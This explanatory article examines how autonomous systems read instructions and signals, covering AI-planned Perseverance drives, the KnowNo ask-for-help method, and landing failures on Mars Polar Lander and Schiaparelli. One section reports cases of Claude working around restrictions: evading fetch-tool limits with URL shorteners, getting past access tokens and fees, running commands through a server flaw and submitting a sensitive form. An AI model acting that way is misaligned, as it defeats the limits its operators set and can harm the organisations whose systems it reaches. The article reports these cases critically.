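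The team replaced the interrupted plan with a shorter one to cover the remaining objectives, and Remote Agent ran it on Friday, 21 May. In the final simulated failure, a thruster was stuck off, and Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters. Two days later, Rayman (1999) reported in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that the test had accomplished 100% of its planned objectives. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reported the same result.

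Those objectives included recovering from failures that the team had chosen in advance. The deadlock was a real failure, and Livingstone could not help with it because its models described the spacecraft's hardware, not Remote Agent's own processes. People noticed the problem because they knew the engine should have stopped by then. Operators who send only goals therefore need a copy of the machine's plan, or they cannot know that a command is missing.

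### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

Engineers wrote Livingstone's models and could read them line by line. A language model learns what dangerous ground looks like from its training data, and nobody can inspect that knowledge in the same way. JPL dealt with this by letting the model propose a route and then checking it.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance made the first AI-planned drives on another planet. JPL led the trial in collaboration with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. NASA describes route planning as a complex task that people normally do by hand. They place waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions.

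According to ScienceAlert's *NASA Rover Drove Across Mars Without Human Control For Two Days*, the AI worked from orbital photographs and digital elevation maps. It identified sand traps, boulder fields, bedrock and rocky outcrops, then produced waypoints that avoided them. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* says that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes photographs from the ground that Claude had not seen. These showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the rover's drivers divided the route more finely there.

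Particle.news' *NASA Confirms Perseverance's First AI-Planned Drives on Mars* calls the engineers' edits minor and says that they checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables in a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the rover, before sending anything to Mars. Anthropic says that Claude wrote the final commands, but Particle.news says that engineers converted the plan into Rover Markup Language, the rover's command format.

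The two drives covered 210 and 246 metres. On the way, the rover's own navigation software processed images and adjusted its path. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the second drive's duration as two and a half hours, an average of about 1.6 metres a minute. ScienceAlert's headline describes the driving accurately but omits the people who reviewed the route.

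Each of the three checks covers different errors. The examples below are a judgement, not findings from the mission.

| Check | Could catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review by the rover's drivers | Sand that is clear only in photographs from the ground | A hazard that no image shows |
| Simulation | A command that exceeds the rover's limits | Ground that is softer than the simulated ground |
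| On-board navigation | A rock in the way | A waypoint in a poor place |

Two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability, because a process that failed on half its drives would still complete two in a row a quarter of the time. The successes also came from the whole process, including the edits, so they don't show how the unedited route would have turned out.

The trial was also easy in one respect, because everyone agreed on the goal. The engineers wanted a safe route across known ground and could recognise one. A household robot gets instructions from people who have not spelled out what they want, and it often has nobody to review its plan.

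### One instruction and three ways to get it wrong

Suppose someone tells a household robot, "Put the cup in the dishwasher." A coffee mug, a steel travel cup and a drinking glass are on the table.

The instruction is ambiguous because more than one reading fits the words and the situation. The speaker could mean the mug, the steel cup, or perhaps the glass. The ambiguity becomes an error only if the robot picks a reading without good grounds and gets it wrong.

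A literal reading of an instruction can miss its purpose. Suppose someone tells a robot to put a dirty mug in the dishwasher, which has just finished and is full of clean dishes. A robot that adds the mug has done exactly what it was told, but the speaker wanted a clean mug and the mug is still dirty.

Over-interpretation is the opposite error. The robot puts the mug in, then clears the plates, throws away a half-eaten sandwich and starts the machine. It has treated a request about one mug as a request to tidy up. The extra steps might sometimes be welcome, but nothing in the instruction supports them.

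These errors have different remedies. The robot can resolve the ambiguity by asking a question. To avoid taking the request too literally, it needs to know what dishwashers are for and check whether this one is full of clean dishes. To guard against over-interpretation, it needs a limit on what it may do beyond the request, especially when it can't undo the result, as with the sandwich.

### Asking when more than one action remains

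A robot needs a rule for when to ask for help, because one that asks about everything saves its owner little work. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced an influential rule, KnowNo, for robots that plan with a language model. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one.

The designer first collects practice cases in which the right action is known. For each case, the language model gives every candidate action a score between 0 and 1, and the designer records the score of the right one. That score may be high, or it may be low because the model scored a wrong action higher.

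Say there are 19 practice cases and the designer wants the right action to be among the robot's candidates at least 85% of the time. She sorts the 19 scores from lowest to highest. To find which score to use as the threshold, she multiplies the tolerated error rate by one more than the number of cases and rounds down. The result is 0.15 × 20 = 3, so she uses the third-lowest score. If the lowest scores are 0.08, 0.17 and 0.22, the threshold is 0.22.

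This works because, if the new case is of the same kind as the practice cases, the score of its right action is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. It falls below the threshold only if it is one of the three lowest, and the chance of that is 3 in 20, or 15%.

In use, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.22. If one remains, it acts. If several remain, it asks. (If none does, it should ask as well.) Here are invented scores for two versions of the instruction:

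| What to put in | "Put the cup in the dishwasher" | "Put the coffee mug in the dishwasher" |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee mug | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Steel cup | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Glass | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| None of these | 0.05 | 0.01 |

For "the cup", the mug and the steel cup both pass, so the robot asks which one the speaker means. A robot that always took the highest score would have loaded the mug without asking. For "the coffee mug", only the mug passes, so the robot goes ahead.

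If the designer wants 95% instead, the calculation gives 0.05 × 20 = 1, and the threshold drops to the lowest score, 0.08. The glass then passes too, so the question about "the cup" has three options. In general, a designer who wants fewer mistakes has to accept more questions or longer ones.

The guarantee holds even if the language model is poor, as long as the practice cases resemble the robot's real work. A poor model gives right actions low scores in the practice cases, which lowers the threshold, so more candidates pass and the robot asks more questions.

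That condition is demanding, because practice cases from tidy kitchens are little evidence of how a robot will do in a garage. The 85% is also an average, so a robot could meet it while doing very well on clear instructions and badly on vague ones. If a task had five steps, each with an independent 85% chance of being right, the whole task would succeed only 44% of the time. KnowNo handles this by calibrating on whole tasks, scoring each by its least certain step.

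*Robots That Ask For Help* found that KnowNo consistently reached the completion rate the user had set, both in simulations and on real robots. KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the methods it was compared with, which did not guarantee that rate.

According to the paper, the calibration covers the robot's choice of action but not errors in what it sees or how it moves. If the vision software labels the steel cup a mug, the robot can be confidently wrong and not ask for help. The method also depends on the person giving correct help when the robot needs it.

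Language models have improved greatly since 2023. A robot using a current one might notice a "hand wash only" label on the steel cup and rule the cup out without having to ask. But if the speaker has in mind one of two identical mugs on the table, the robot can't work out which one, however capable its model is.

### The cost of a question and the cost of a wrong guess

KnowNo controls how often the robot is wrong, but not how serious each mistake is. Ruining a cup in the dishwasher is worse than washing the wrong mug, so a designer would want the robot to ask more readily when the heat could damage an item.

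A short calculation makes the trade-off explicit. Let *p* be the chance that the robot's best guess is wrong, *W* the cost of a wrong action, *Q* the cost of a question, and *r* the chance that the person's answer is wrong. Guessing costs *pW* on average. Asking costs *Q* + *rW*. The robot should therefore ask when

(*p* − *r*) × *W* > *Q*.

We measure losses in minutes of the person's time, and assume that a question takes half a minute and that 2% of answers are wrong. For simplicity, we also treat the scores in the table as true probabilities, which KnowNo does not require.

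| Situation | *p* | *W* | (*p* − *r*) × *W* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The cup"; a mistake is easy to undo | 0.42 | 2 | 0.80 | Ask |
| "The coffee mug"; a mistake is easy to undo | 0.07 | 2 | 0.10 | Act |
| "The coffee mug"; a mistake ruins a cup | 0.07 | 60 | 3.00 | Ask |

The last two rows have the same uncertainty but opposite answers. A designer can allow for this by setting a stricter target for actions with serious consequences, or by requiring confirmation for a few of them no matter how confident the robot is. Two-step commands on spacecraft follow the same principle.

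Questions also take up staff time. A warehouse robot that does 200 jobs a day and asks a question about 30% of them will ask the staff 60 questions, which takes half an hour at half a minute each. Cutting the number of questions by 10–24% would save a worthwhile 6 to 14 a day but still leave at least 46.

A worker who answers dozens of questions a day may start pressing the first button without reading. In the formula, *r* then rises towards *p*, and once they are equal the questions have no benefit. The robot will still look careful because it keeps asking. An occasional question with a known answer would show whether people are paying attention.

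How long a robot waits for an answer depends on how far away the person is. A rover on Mars would lose far more than half a minute to the signal delay each time it asked a question. Perseverance's team avoided that delay by reviewing the route on Earth before the drive began. A household robot that is unsure what an instruction means can start with whatever all the readings have in common, such as going to the table, and ask on the way.

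### Software agents that work around a restriction

People also give goals in ordinary language to AI agents that use websites and other software. These agents can treat a restriction as an obstacle to get around, even though the person who set it meant for them to stop.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases of this kind involving Claude. In some, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In others, it used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages. It also exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

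The URL shorteners show how an agent can read a limit too literally and over-interpret a request at the same time. If a tool blocks certain addresses, a short address that leads to the same page may get through. An agent that uses the short address has read the limit literally, as a rule about addresses rather than the pages behind them. It has also taken a request for information as permission to get it by any means that works.

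Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September 2026. Outsiders will find this hard to check, because Anthropic was assessing its own product and withheld details to protect the organisations involved. Readers also can't tell from a list of cases how often the behaviour occurs without knowing the number of tasks in which nothing went wrong.

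Under Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, a model in such situations should fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that Microsoft intends the draft to guide the development of its models in 2027 and beyond. The rule therefore describes what Microsoft wants, and experiments are needed to find out whether training can reliably produce this behavior.

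Part of this applies to physical machines. A robot that may not enter a marked area could obey the letter of the rule and still push a trolley into the area. The designer should state the effect to prevent, which might be any moving object in the area, and not only where the robot itself may go. When a restriction stops the robot, the robot should also report which one, so that a person can lift it or change the task.

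Hardware can enforce some limits more firmly than a filter on web addresses can. If an interlock cuts the power to a motor, no software command can make that motor push. But the interlock disables only that motor, and the robot may be able to cause the same harm with another one.

Failing a task is often safer for software than for a machine in motion. An agent that can't reach a web page can usually give up and leave everything as it was, although it can't take back a form it has already sent. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil can't safely stop and let go. A designer who gives such a machine a rule to fail first must also specify what it does with the half-finished task.

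## Deciding whether a signal means that an event has happened

Software can prompt an operator to clarify a command, but it has only sensor readings to determine whether a spacecraft has landed. It converts these readings into a belief, which here means a stored value that the rest of the software treats as fact. For example, the software reads the voltage of a switch on a landing leg at regular intervals and compares it with a threshold to get a yes or a no. It may then apply a persistence check, which requires a signal to last for a set time or number of readings before it counts. It stores the result as a flag, a true-or-false value that other parts of the software act on, sometimes much later.

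A false belief can enter at any of these steps.

### Mars Polar Lander: a touchdown signal from 1,500 metres up

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It turned its antenna away from Earth to enter the atmosphere, as planned, and nobody heard from it again. It sent no telemetry during the descent, so every explanation of the loss is an inference from the design, the code and tests on similar hardware. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives the probable cause as a premature shutdown of the descent engines.

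Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The software was supposed to cut the engines as soon as one leg indicated contact. It had to do so within 50 milliseconds, because engines that kept pushing could tip the lander over. In the reconstruction, the error developed like this:

1. About 1,500 metres up, with the lander still on its parachute, the legs unfolded. The jolt could make a sensor indicate contact for a few hundredths of a second.
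2. The software was already reading each sensor every 10 milliseconds. If two readings in a row indicated contact, it set that leg's touchdown flag to true.
3. The leg stopped shaking and its sensor went back to indicating no contact. The flag stayed true, because no line of the program set it back to false.
4. About 63 seconds after the legs had finished unfolding, the radar detected that the lander was 40 metres up. The software now tested the sensors. Any sensor that indicated contact at this height had to be faulty, and the software would ignore it. All the sensors were reading correctly by then, so they passed.
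5. The software enabled engine shutdown, which required a true flag and a healthy sensor. It had both, so it cut the engines.

The test in step 4 used the sensor's current reading, while the shutdown in step 5 used a conclusion from a minute earlier.

The lander was falling at about 13 metres a second when the engines stopped. Gravity on Mars adds about 3.7 metres a second every second, so after the lander fell another 40 metres its speed would be √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 metres a second. JPL gives 22 in one passage and about 20 in another, and the lander could not have survived an impact at either speed.

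The team working on the next lander, planned for 2001, fixed the error with one line of code that sets the flag to false before each new comparison. A true flag then means that the last two readings both indicated contact, rather than only that two readings in a row did so at some time since the software started.

Whether the jolt would set a flag depended on how long it lasted. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one shorter than 10 never does. In between, it depends on when the readings fall. Engineers unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures and measured the false signals:

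| Test | First leg | Second leg | Third leg | Legs that would have set a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 ms | 26.5 ms | 7.3 ms | Second |
| 2 | 16 ms | 12 ms | 25 ms | First and third |

A signal from one leg was enough to stop the engines, so the lander would have crashed if either test had been part of a real landing. The tests are good evidence that the error would have destroyed Mars Polar Lander if it reached that point in its descent, but they can't establish that it did. Although the review board found other weaknesses that could have ended the mission, it still had "little doubt" about the cause.

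### How the error survived the tests

A rule in the system requirements should have prevented the loss. It barred the software from using the touchdown sensors until the spacecraft was 12 metres above the surface, a height the project later changed to 40. The rule was meant to guard against failed sensors and brief false signals, but its text did not explain this. Engineers left the rule out when they carried the requirements over into the software specification, so the programmers had no instruction to discard early readings and the testers had no requirement to check that the software did so.

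Under another requirement, the software had to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere. This was meant to keep the computer's workload constant, because sudden changes in workload had caused trouble on earlier missions. As a result, the software was reading the sensors during the one event that disturbed them.

Some of the engineers knew about the false signals, which had appeared in a test of the legs on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later the programmers went through the touchdown code with reviewers, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend, and nobody mentioned the false signals.

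The best chance to catch the error came on 4 June 1998, when the team unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running. A mistake in a drawing had led technicians to wire the sensors wrongly, so the software detected nothing, even when the technicians pushed up on the footpads. They corrected the wiring, pushed the footpads again and got a touchdown signal, but they did not unfold the legs again.

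The team also simulated a sensor stuck in the "contact" position. The software ignored it, as intended, which gave the engineers some confidence in the design. But a stuck sensor still indicates contact at 40 metres, where the software checks for it, whereas a jolt ends long before then.

After the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for ways Mars Polar Lander's landing could fail. They drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to everything that could cause it, and included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin described the software and its tests to them, and they had no concerns afterward. This check was weak because the experts relied on an account of what the code was meant to do. They finished their report two days before the landing.

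A test run on the 2001 lander eventually exposed the error by accident. An engineer pressed the simulated-touchdown button too early, noticed the mistake and let go, but the software still cut the engines prematurely.

### How long a signal should last before it counts

A stricter persistence check could also have rejected the jolt, but it would have used up the time available for stopping the engines.

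Suppose the software requires *n* readings in a row, 10 milliseconds apart. These span 10 × (*n* − 1) milliseconds, so a false signal shorter than that can never be accepted as a touchdown, while one that lasts 10 × *n* milliseconds or more always will be. In tests on the legs, false signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. After a real touchdown, the software waits up to 10 milliseconds for the first reading and then has to wait for the others.

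| Readings required | Always rejects false signals shorter than | Chance that a 33 ms false signal passes | Time to recognise a real touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 ms | 100% | 10–20 ms |
| 3 | 20 ms | 100% | 20–30 ms |
| 4 | 30 ms | 30% | 30–40 ms |
| 5 | 40 ms | 0% | 40–50 ms |

Only the rule in the last row rejects the 33-millisecond signal every time, and it leaves between 0 and 10 milliseconds to shut the engines down. If a leg bounced and lost contact for one reading, the count would start again and the software would miss the deadline. Discarding every reading from above 40 metres adds no delay, because the jolt ends at least a minute before the software acts on the flag.

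Persistence checks work best against errors that are brief and independent of each other. If a sensor gives a false reading at random once in 1,000 readings, the chance that two consecutive readings are both false is one in a million. But when a leg is shaking, a reading taken 10 milliseconds after a false one is likely to be false too, so the second reading adds little evidence to the first.

A flag that never clears also weakens a check that would otherwise be adequate. The touchdown software started about 12 minutes before the 40-metre mark. At 100 readings a second from each of three legs, it took 216,000 readings in that time. With the one-in-a-million error above, random noise alone would have about a 19% chance of setting a flag. If only the last ten seconds before touchdown counted, the chance would be about 0.3%.

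### Schiaparelli: an altitude below the ground

Schiaparelli, a European test lander, sent telemetry during its descent to Mars on 19 October 2016, so investigators could follow its failure almost second by second. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) traces the crash to how the software handled a rotation sensor that had reached the top of its range.

The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound and set the lander swinging about 2.5 times a second. The lander briefly rotated faster than its sensor could measure. The sensor was working correctly and raised a flag to show that it had reached its limit. While the flag was up, the navigation software treated the lander as rotating steadily at the sensor's maximum rate.

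The project believed that the flag would last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. At an assumed maximum rate of 150 degrees a second, a 15-millisecond flag would add about 2 degrees to the estimated orientation. Schiaparelli built up an error of roughly 165 degrees, which would require the flag to last 1.1 seconds. The real lander would have reversed its swing about five times in that period, but the software calculated that it kept turning the same way until it was almost upside down.

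The orientation error became an altitude error when the radar came on. The radar measured distance along the lander's axis, and the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the estimated tilt to get the height. For a lander hanging almost straight down 4 kilometres above the ground, the result should be close to 4 kilometres. With an estimated tilt of 165 degrees, whose cosine is −0.97, the software would instead get −3.9 kilometres, a height below the ground.

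| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The software triggers the parachute; the sensor saturates soon afterwards |
| 14:46:19 | The radar comes on |
| 14:46:46 | The software starts using the radar data |
| 14:46:49 | The lander drops its back shell and parachute |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, about 3.7 km up |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 m/s |

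The thrusters were due to stop when a measure of the lander's energy, based on its height and falling speed, dropped below a limit. A large negative height met that condition immediately, so the thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, and the lander switched on the equipment it was meant to use on the ground.

The software had detected a conflict between the radar data and the motion it had calculated from the other sensors, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any such conflict would come from a radar fault. They also knew that the craft could not land without radar, so after the waiting time the software used the radar data anyway. It combined a correct distance with a wrong orientation, and the program did not check whether the orientation was wrong.

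A plausibility check, which rejects values that cannot be true, would have caught this. The inquiry recommended several, such as checking that the altitude isn't negative and that it hasn't dropped from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in a second. These two checks show only that something in the calculation is wrong, but the radar echoes also showed which value was wrong. An upside-down lander would have pointed its radar at the sky, so echoes from the ground meant that the error was in the orientation.

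Once the software rejects a value, it needs a replacement. The inquiry thought that Schiaparelli might still have landed safely with a backup mode that used the radar to measure the lander's tilt from the vertical, but the project had not written one. A check can also reject a correct value, as in 2023, when software on the Japanese Moon lander HAKUTO-R discarded a correct altitude.

The inquiry also blamed poor modelling of the parachute and poor control of what suppliers delivered. When the project accepted the sensor, nobody measured how long its saturation flag lasted, and nobody tested its behaviour at saturation afterwards. If the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded, and the missing checks might have gone unnoticed until a later mission.

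### Apollo 14: making the computer ignore a signal

On Apollo 14, in February 1971, people found a false signal before the software could act on it. The lunar module's button for abandoning the landing had an intermittent short circuit in its switch. Drake (1971), in *LM Hybrid Simulator Support of The Apollo 14 Mission*, puts the discovery about four hours before the descent was due to begin. According to Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, engineers traced the signal to one set of contacts in the switch and found that tapping the instrument panel made it go away.

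The signal did no harm in orbit, because the software ignored the button until the descent engine was running. After that, a routine checked for an abort signal every quarter of a second. If the short circuit came back during the descent, the computer would fly the astronauts back up to orbit. A persistence check would have given little protection, because the false signal might last until somebody tapped the panel.

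The routine first checked a flag that showed whether aborts were allowed. According to *Masking the Abort Discrete* (Fjeld, 2009), Don Eyles, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considered clearing that flag as a remedy, but the ignition software set it again 0.2 seconds after the engine started. The crew would have had to clear it by hand while the engine was starting, and a false signal in those few seconds would still have ended the landing.

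The routine also checked a memory location that held the number of the program currently running. If that was an abort program, the routine had no reason to start another. So the crew could enter the number of an abort program, 71, and the computer would behave as if an abort were already under way. But other software used the same number. The ignition software would open the throttle fully and hand over to automatic guidance only if it found 63, the number of the normal descent program. The crew therefore had to do some of its work themselves:

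1. Before ignition, Edgar Mitchell entered 71.
2. After 26 seconds of low thrust, Alan Shepard was to push the throttle to full by hand. He was two seconds late.
3. Mitchell set the flag that let the guidance software steer, then cleared the flag that allowed aborts.
4. Mitchell restored the number 63, and Shepard moved his throttle to minimum so that the automatic control could take over.

The last step mattered because the number also determined how much weight the computer gave to the landing radar. With the wrong number, the computer would have corrected its height estimate by 35% of the difference between that estimate and the radar reading, even at high altitude, where the correction normally started from zero. Fjeld expects that this would have made the ride rough.

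The landing went ahead, but the astronauts could no longer abort quickly, because Mitchell would first have had to type about 16 keystrokes to allow aborts again. This was reasonable for a crew who knew about the fault and had practised fallback procedures, but it would be a bad permanent design. A better design might require two sets of contacts in the button to agree, though a single broken contact could then block a real abort.

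### The Soviet satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Four more reports followed. The computer was processing data from a satellite that watched American missile fields for the bright infrared light of rocket exhaust.

The satellite had probably detected sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, would have pointed at the Sun at the time of the alarm. High clouds over the base could therefore have reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The designers had chosen a view that grazed the edge of the Earth so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light, but clouds high enough would have been above most of that air. Forden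 and his colleagues call this explanation a guess. It fits the finding of a Soviet commission, which reportedly blamed the way the software processed the signal in difficult lighting.

If the explanation is right, the five reported launches were much weaker evidence than five independent detections would have been, because all five resulted from the position of the Sun, though different clouds reflected the light. The computer nevertheless raised its warning from a single launch to a missile attack as the count rose.

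Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite command centre, reported to the next level of command that he thought the alarm was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system had also entered service only nine months earlier and was known for false alarms, and operators could not see a launch in the satellite's images. Physics Today adds that the more reliable ground radars detected nothing unusual. The crew had found no malfunction when they checked the equipment and software, but such checks are meant to find broken parts and would not reveal a misreading.

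To illustrate with invented numbers how much these reasons could count, suppose the chance of an attack on any night is 1 in 100,000, the satellites would certainly detect one, and they give a false alarm on one night in 100. After an alarm, the odds of a real attack are only about 1 to 1,000. If operators would see a real launch nine times out of ten, failing to see one lowers the odds to about 1 to 10,000. In a severe crisis, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of attack, the same calculation gives 1 to 100. Petrov's judgement was therefore sound on this evidence, but he could not have been certain, and relations between the two countries were very tense that autumn.

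### How close the false alarm came to starting a war

Many accounts say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The Arms Control Association reports that he said he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. But *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) says that the alarm seems to have gone up the chain automatically as far as the General Staff, followed by Petrov's assessment.

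Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated", mainly because of how the Soviet Union planned to respond to an attack. Its missiles could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime. The leadership first had to issue a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit such an order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Under this procedure, even if the leadership had fully believed the false satellite warning, it would have stopped at the preliminary command.

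Of the safeguards described earlier, the preliminary command was an interlock and the explosions were independent evidence, because sunlight on clouds could not produce an explosion in Russia.

The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), where Podvig works, adds that at least three levels of command stood between Petrov's centre and a decision to act. It also defends Petrov, who didn't know what would happen if he confirmed the alarm or said nothing.

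Podvig argues persuasively that Petrov was not the only barrier to a launch. It is harder to know what frightened leaders would have done. Almost no documentary record exists, so historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and a written procedure is imperfect evidence of how people behave in a crisis. A preliminary command would also have removed one of the barriers while the alarm was still in doubt. Podvig himself, with two co-authors, called the incident "all but disastrous" in 2000.

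Other Soviet alarms began with test data. In January 1978 the commander of a radar station in the Far East ran a training program on the operational computer to impress a visiting official, without telling his superiors. The program simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre. The early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Labelling the data as training data all the way up the chain would have prevented the false alarm, just as a label could have distinguished Ariane 5's fault report from a measurement.

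The Soviet Union apparently responded to the 1983 alarm by adding a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a very different angle. If sunlight dazzled one satellite, the other would still have a clear view. A second satellite close to the first would have been much less useful, because the same clouds could have caused false alarms on both.

### Rules for turning a signal into a belief

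The specification should give, for every flag, the event that sets it, the event that clears it, and the longest time it may stay set. For Schiaparelli's saturation flag, the longest time was the critical item, and a test could have measured it before launch.

Designers who require independent evidence should ask what single event could make all the sources wrong together. A rule requiring two legs to indicate contact would have saved the 2001 lander in the first of its two leg tests, where one leg set its flag, but not in the second, where two did. All three legs shook for the same reason. An accelerometer, which would have measured the jolt of the landing itself, might have been a better second source if the software also checked when the jolt occurred.

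Checks for impossible values should also cover how fast a value changes and whether it agrees with other readings. The loss of Ariane 5 showed that the specification must also define what the software does after it rejects a value.

The software should also check whether an event is possible in the current phase of flight. From 40 metres up, Mars Polar Lander needed at least 2.3 seconds to reach the ground even with its engines off, so any touchdown signal in the first two seconds after it reached that height was false. However, the software also has to work out which phase the craft is in. Schiaparelli's software entered the final landing phase because of the false altitude, then correctly applied the rules for that phase. A clock would have been a useful second source, since the software registered a landing 71 seconds earlier than expected.

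Applied to Mars Polar Lander, these rules might produce the following touchdown logic:

1. Above 40 metres, keep reading the sensors so that the workload stays constant, but discard the readings.
2. At 40 metres, set every touchdown flag to false and exclude any sensor that already indicates contact.
3. For the next two seconds, ignore all touchdown signals.
4. After that, update each flag at every reading, so that it is true only if the last two readings both indicated contact.
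5. Cut the engines when any healthy leg has a true flag.

The order matters because if the programmers had added the two-second wait but kept the old flag, the engines would still have stopped too early, just two seconds later. The list also leaves out a second source of evidence for touchdown. The engines must stop within 50 milliseconds, and waiting for another sensor to confirm touchdown could tip the lander over, so the designer has to rely more on timing. The Soviet General Staff had minutes, so its procedure could include waiting for confirmation.

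JPL's review board recommended that test plans include brief false signals as well as failed sensors. For a touchdown sensor, that means sending a short pulse in each phase of the descent. The simulation then has to continue to the ground, because the fault in Mars Polar Lander's software would not have become apparent until a minute after the pulse ended.

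## Weighing a new measurement against the machine's own estimate

Height and speed are quantities, not true-or-false values like a touchdown flag, and a spacecraft usually has two ways to work them out. Its software can predict the current height from the height a moment ago, and a sensor can measure it. The two results rarely match exactly, so a program called a navigation filter combines them into the state estimate. The filter may discard a measurement that differs too much from the prediction.

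Discarding readings protects a spacecraft from a broken sensor, but it does harm when the sensor is right and the prediction is wrong. In 2023 the Japanese Moon lander HAKUTO-R discarded correct readings and ran out of fuel about 5 kilometres above the surface. NASA's DART spacecraft followed the opposite rule in 2005. Its software discarded the estimate and restarted from a sensor with a small constant error, and the craft hit the satellite it was meant to approach.

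### Predicting, measuring and blending

The standard navigation filter is a version of the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 and NASA adapted for Apollo. Suppose a lander is coming straight down at 50 metres a second and its filter runs once a second:

1. The last height estimate was 5,050 metres, so the filter predicts 5,000 metres now.
2. A laser rangefinder measures 5,020 metres, 20 metres more than the prediction.
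3. The filter blends the two: new estimate = prediction + gain × difference.

The gain is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the rangefinder reading would have no effect on the estimate, and at 1 it would replace the estimate. With a gain of 0.2, the new estimate is 5,000 + 0.2 × 20 = 5,004 metres.

The filter calculates the gain from the size of the errors it expects. Let *P* be the square of the prediction's typical error and *R* the square of the sensor's. Then the gain is *P* / (*P* + *R*). If the prediction is typically off by 10 metres and the sensor by 20, the gain is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2. Engineers supply *R*, but the filter keeps its own running value of *P*, which falls with each reading it accepts and rises with each prediction. (A real filter does this for many quantities at once, with matrices in place of single numbers.)

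The rejection test uses the same two values. The typical difference between prediction and reading should be √(*P* + *R*), or about 22 metres here, and a designer might set the limit at three times that, 67 metres. The reading of 5,020 passes, but a reading of 5,300 would fail, and the filter would keep its prediction of 5,000. Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, explain that a filter for a purely linear problem wouldn't need this test. Real motion and sensors are not linear, so the filter relies on approximations that hold only for small differences.

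The test will sometimes reject a good reading. If the errors follow a bell curve, a limit of three times the typical difference discards about one good reading in 370. Delay can also cause a good reading to be rejected. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* warns that camera-based systems are particularly prone to delay because images take time to process. If the lander's filter treated a perfect reading from 1.5 seconds ago as current, the reading would be 75 metres off and fail the test.

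### How a filter can shut out the truth for good

Both the gain and the limit depend on *P*, the filter's calculation of its own error, which may be wrong. Suppose the speed used in the predictions is off by 2 metres a second, and the filter can correct the height but not the speed. Each second the predicted height drifts another 2 metres, and the blending step removes part of the accumulated error. The error settles at 2 metres divided by the gain, where each correction cancels the new drift.

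| | Realistic *P* | *P* too small |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error the filter assigns to its prediction | 10 m | 2.9 m |
| Gain | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Limit for rejection | 67 m | 61 m |
| Where the error would settle | 10 m | 100 m |
| Result | Every reading passes | Every reading from the 47th on fails |

In the right-hand column, the error crosses the limit before it reaches 100 metres. (The calculation leaves out sensor noise, which would slightly change when this happens.) After that, the filter rejects every rangefinder reading, even though the readings are correct, and the error grows by 2 metres every second. The limit also rises with *P*, but by less than a metre in the next minute, while the error grows by 120 metres, so the filter never accepts a reading again.

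For a filter in this condition, Carpenter and D'Souza recommend resetting the uncertainty and keeping the estimate. If the software sets *P* to 10,000 a minute after the first rejection, the limit jumps to 306 metres. The filter then accepts the measurement despite the 181-metre gap, and a gain of 0.96 removes 174 metres of that gap at once. The speed is still wrong, though, so the error will come back unless the filter can estimate the speed too. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) advises designers to have the filter estimate constant sensor errors and unmodelled accelerations along with position and speed.

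A filter can get other quantities in the same state estimate wrong. Japan lost its Hitomi telescope in 2016 after the software calculated a rotation that was not happening.

### HAKUTO-R: a correct altitude rejected as a fault

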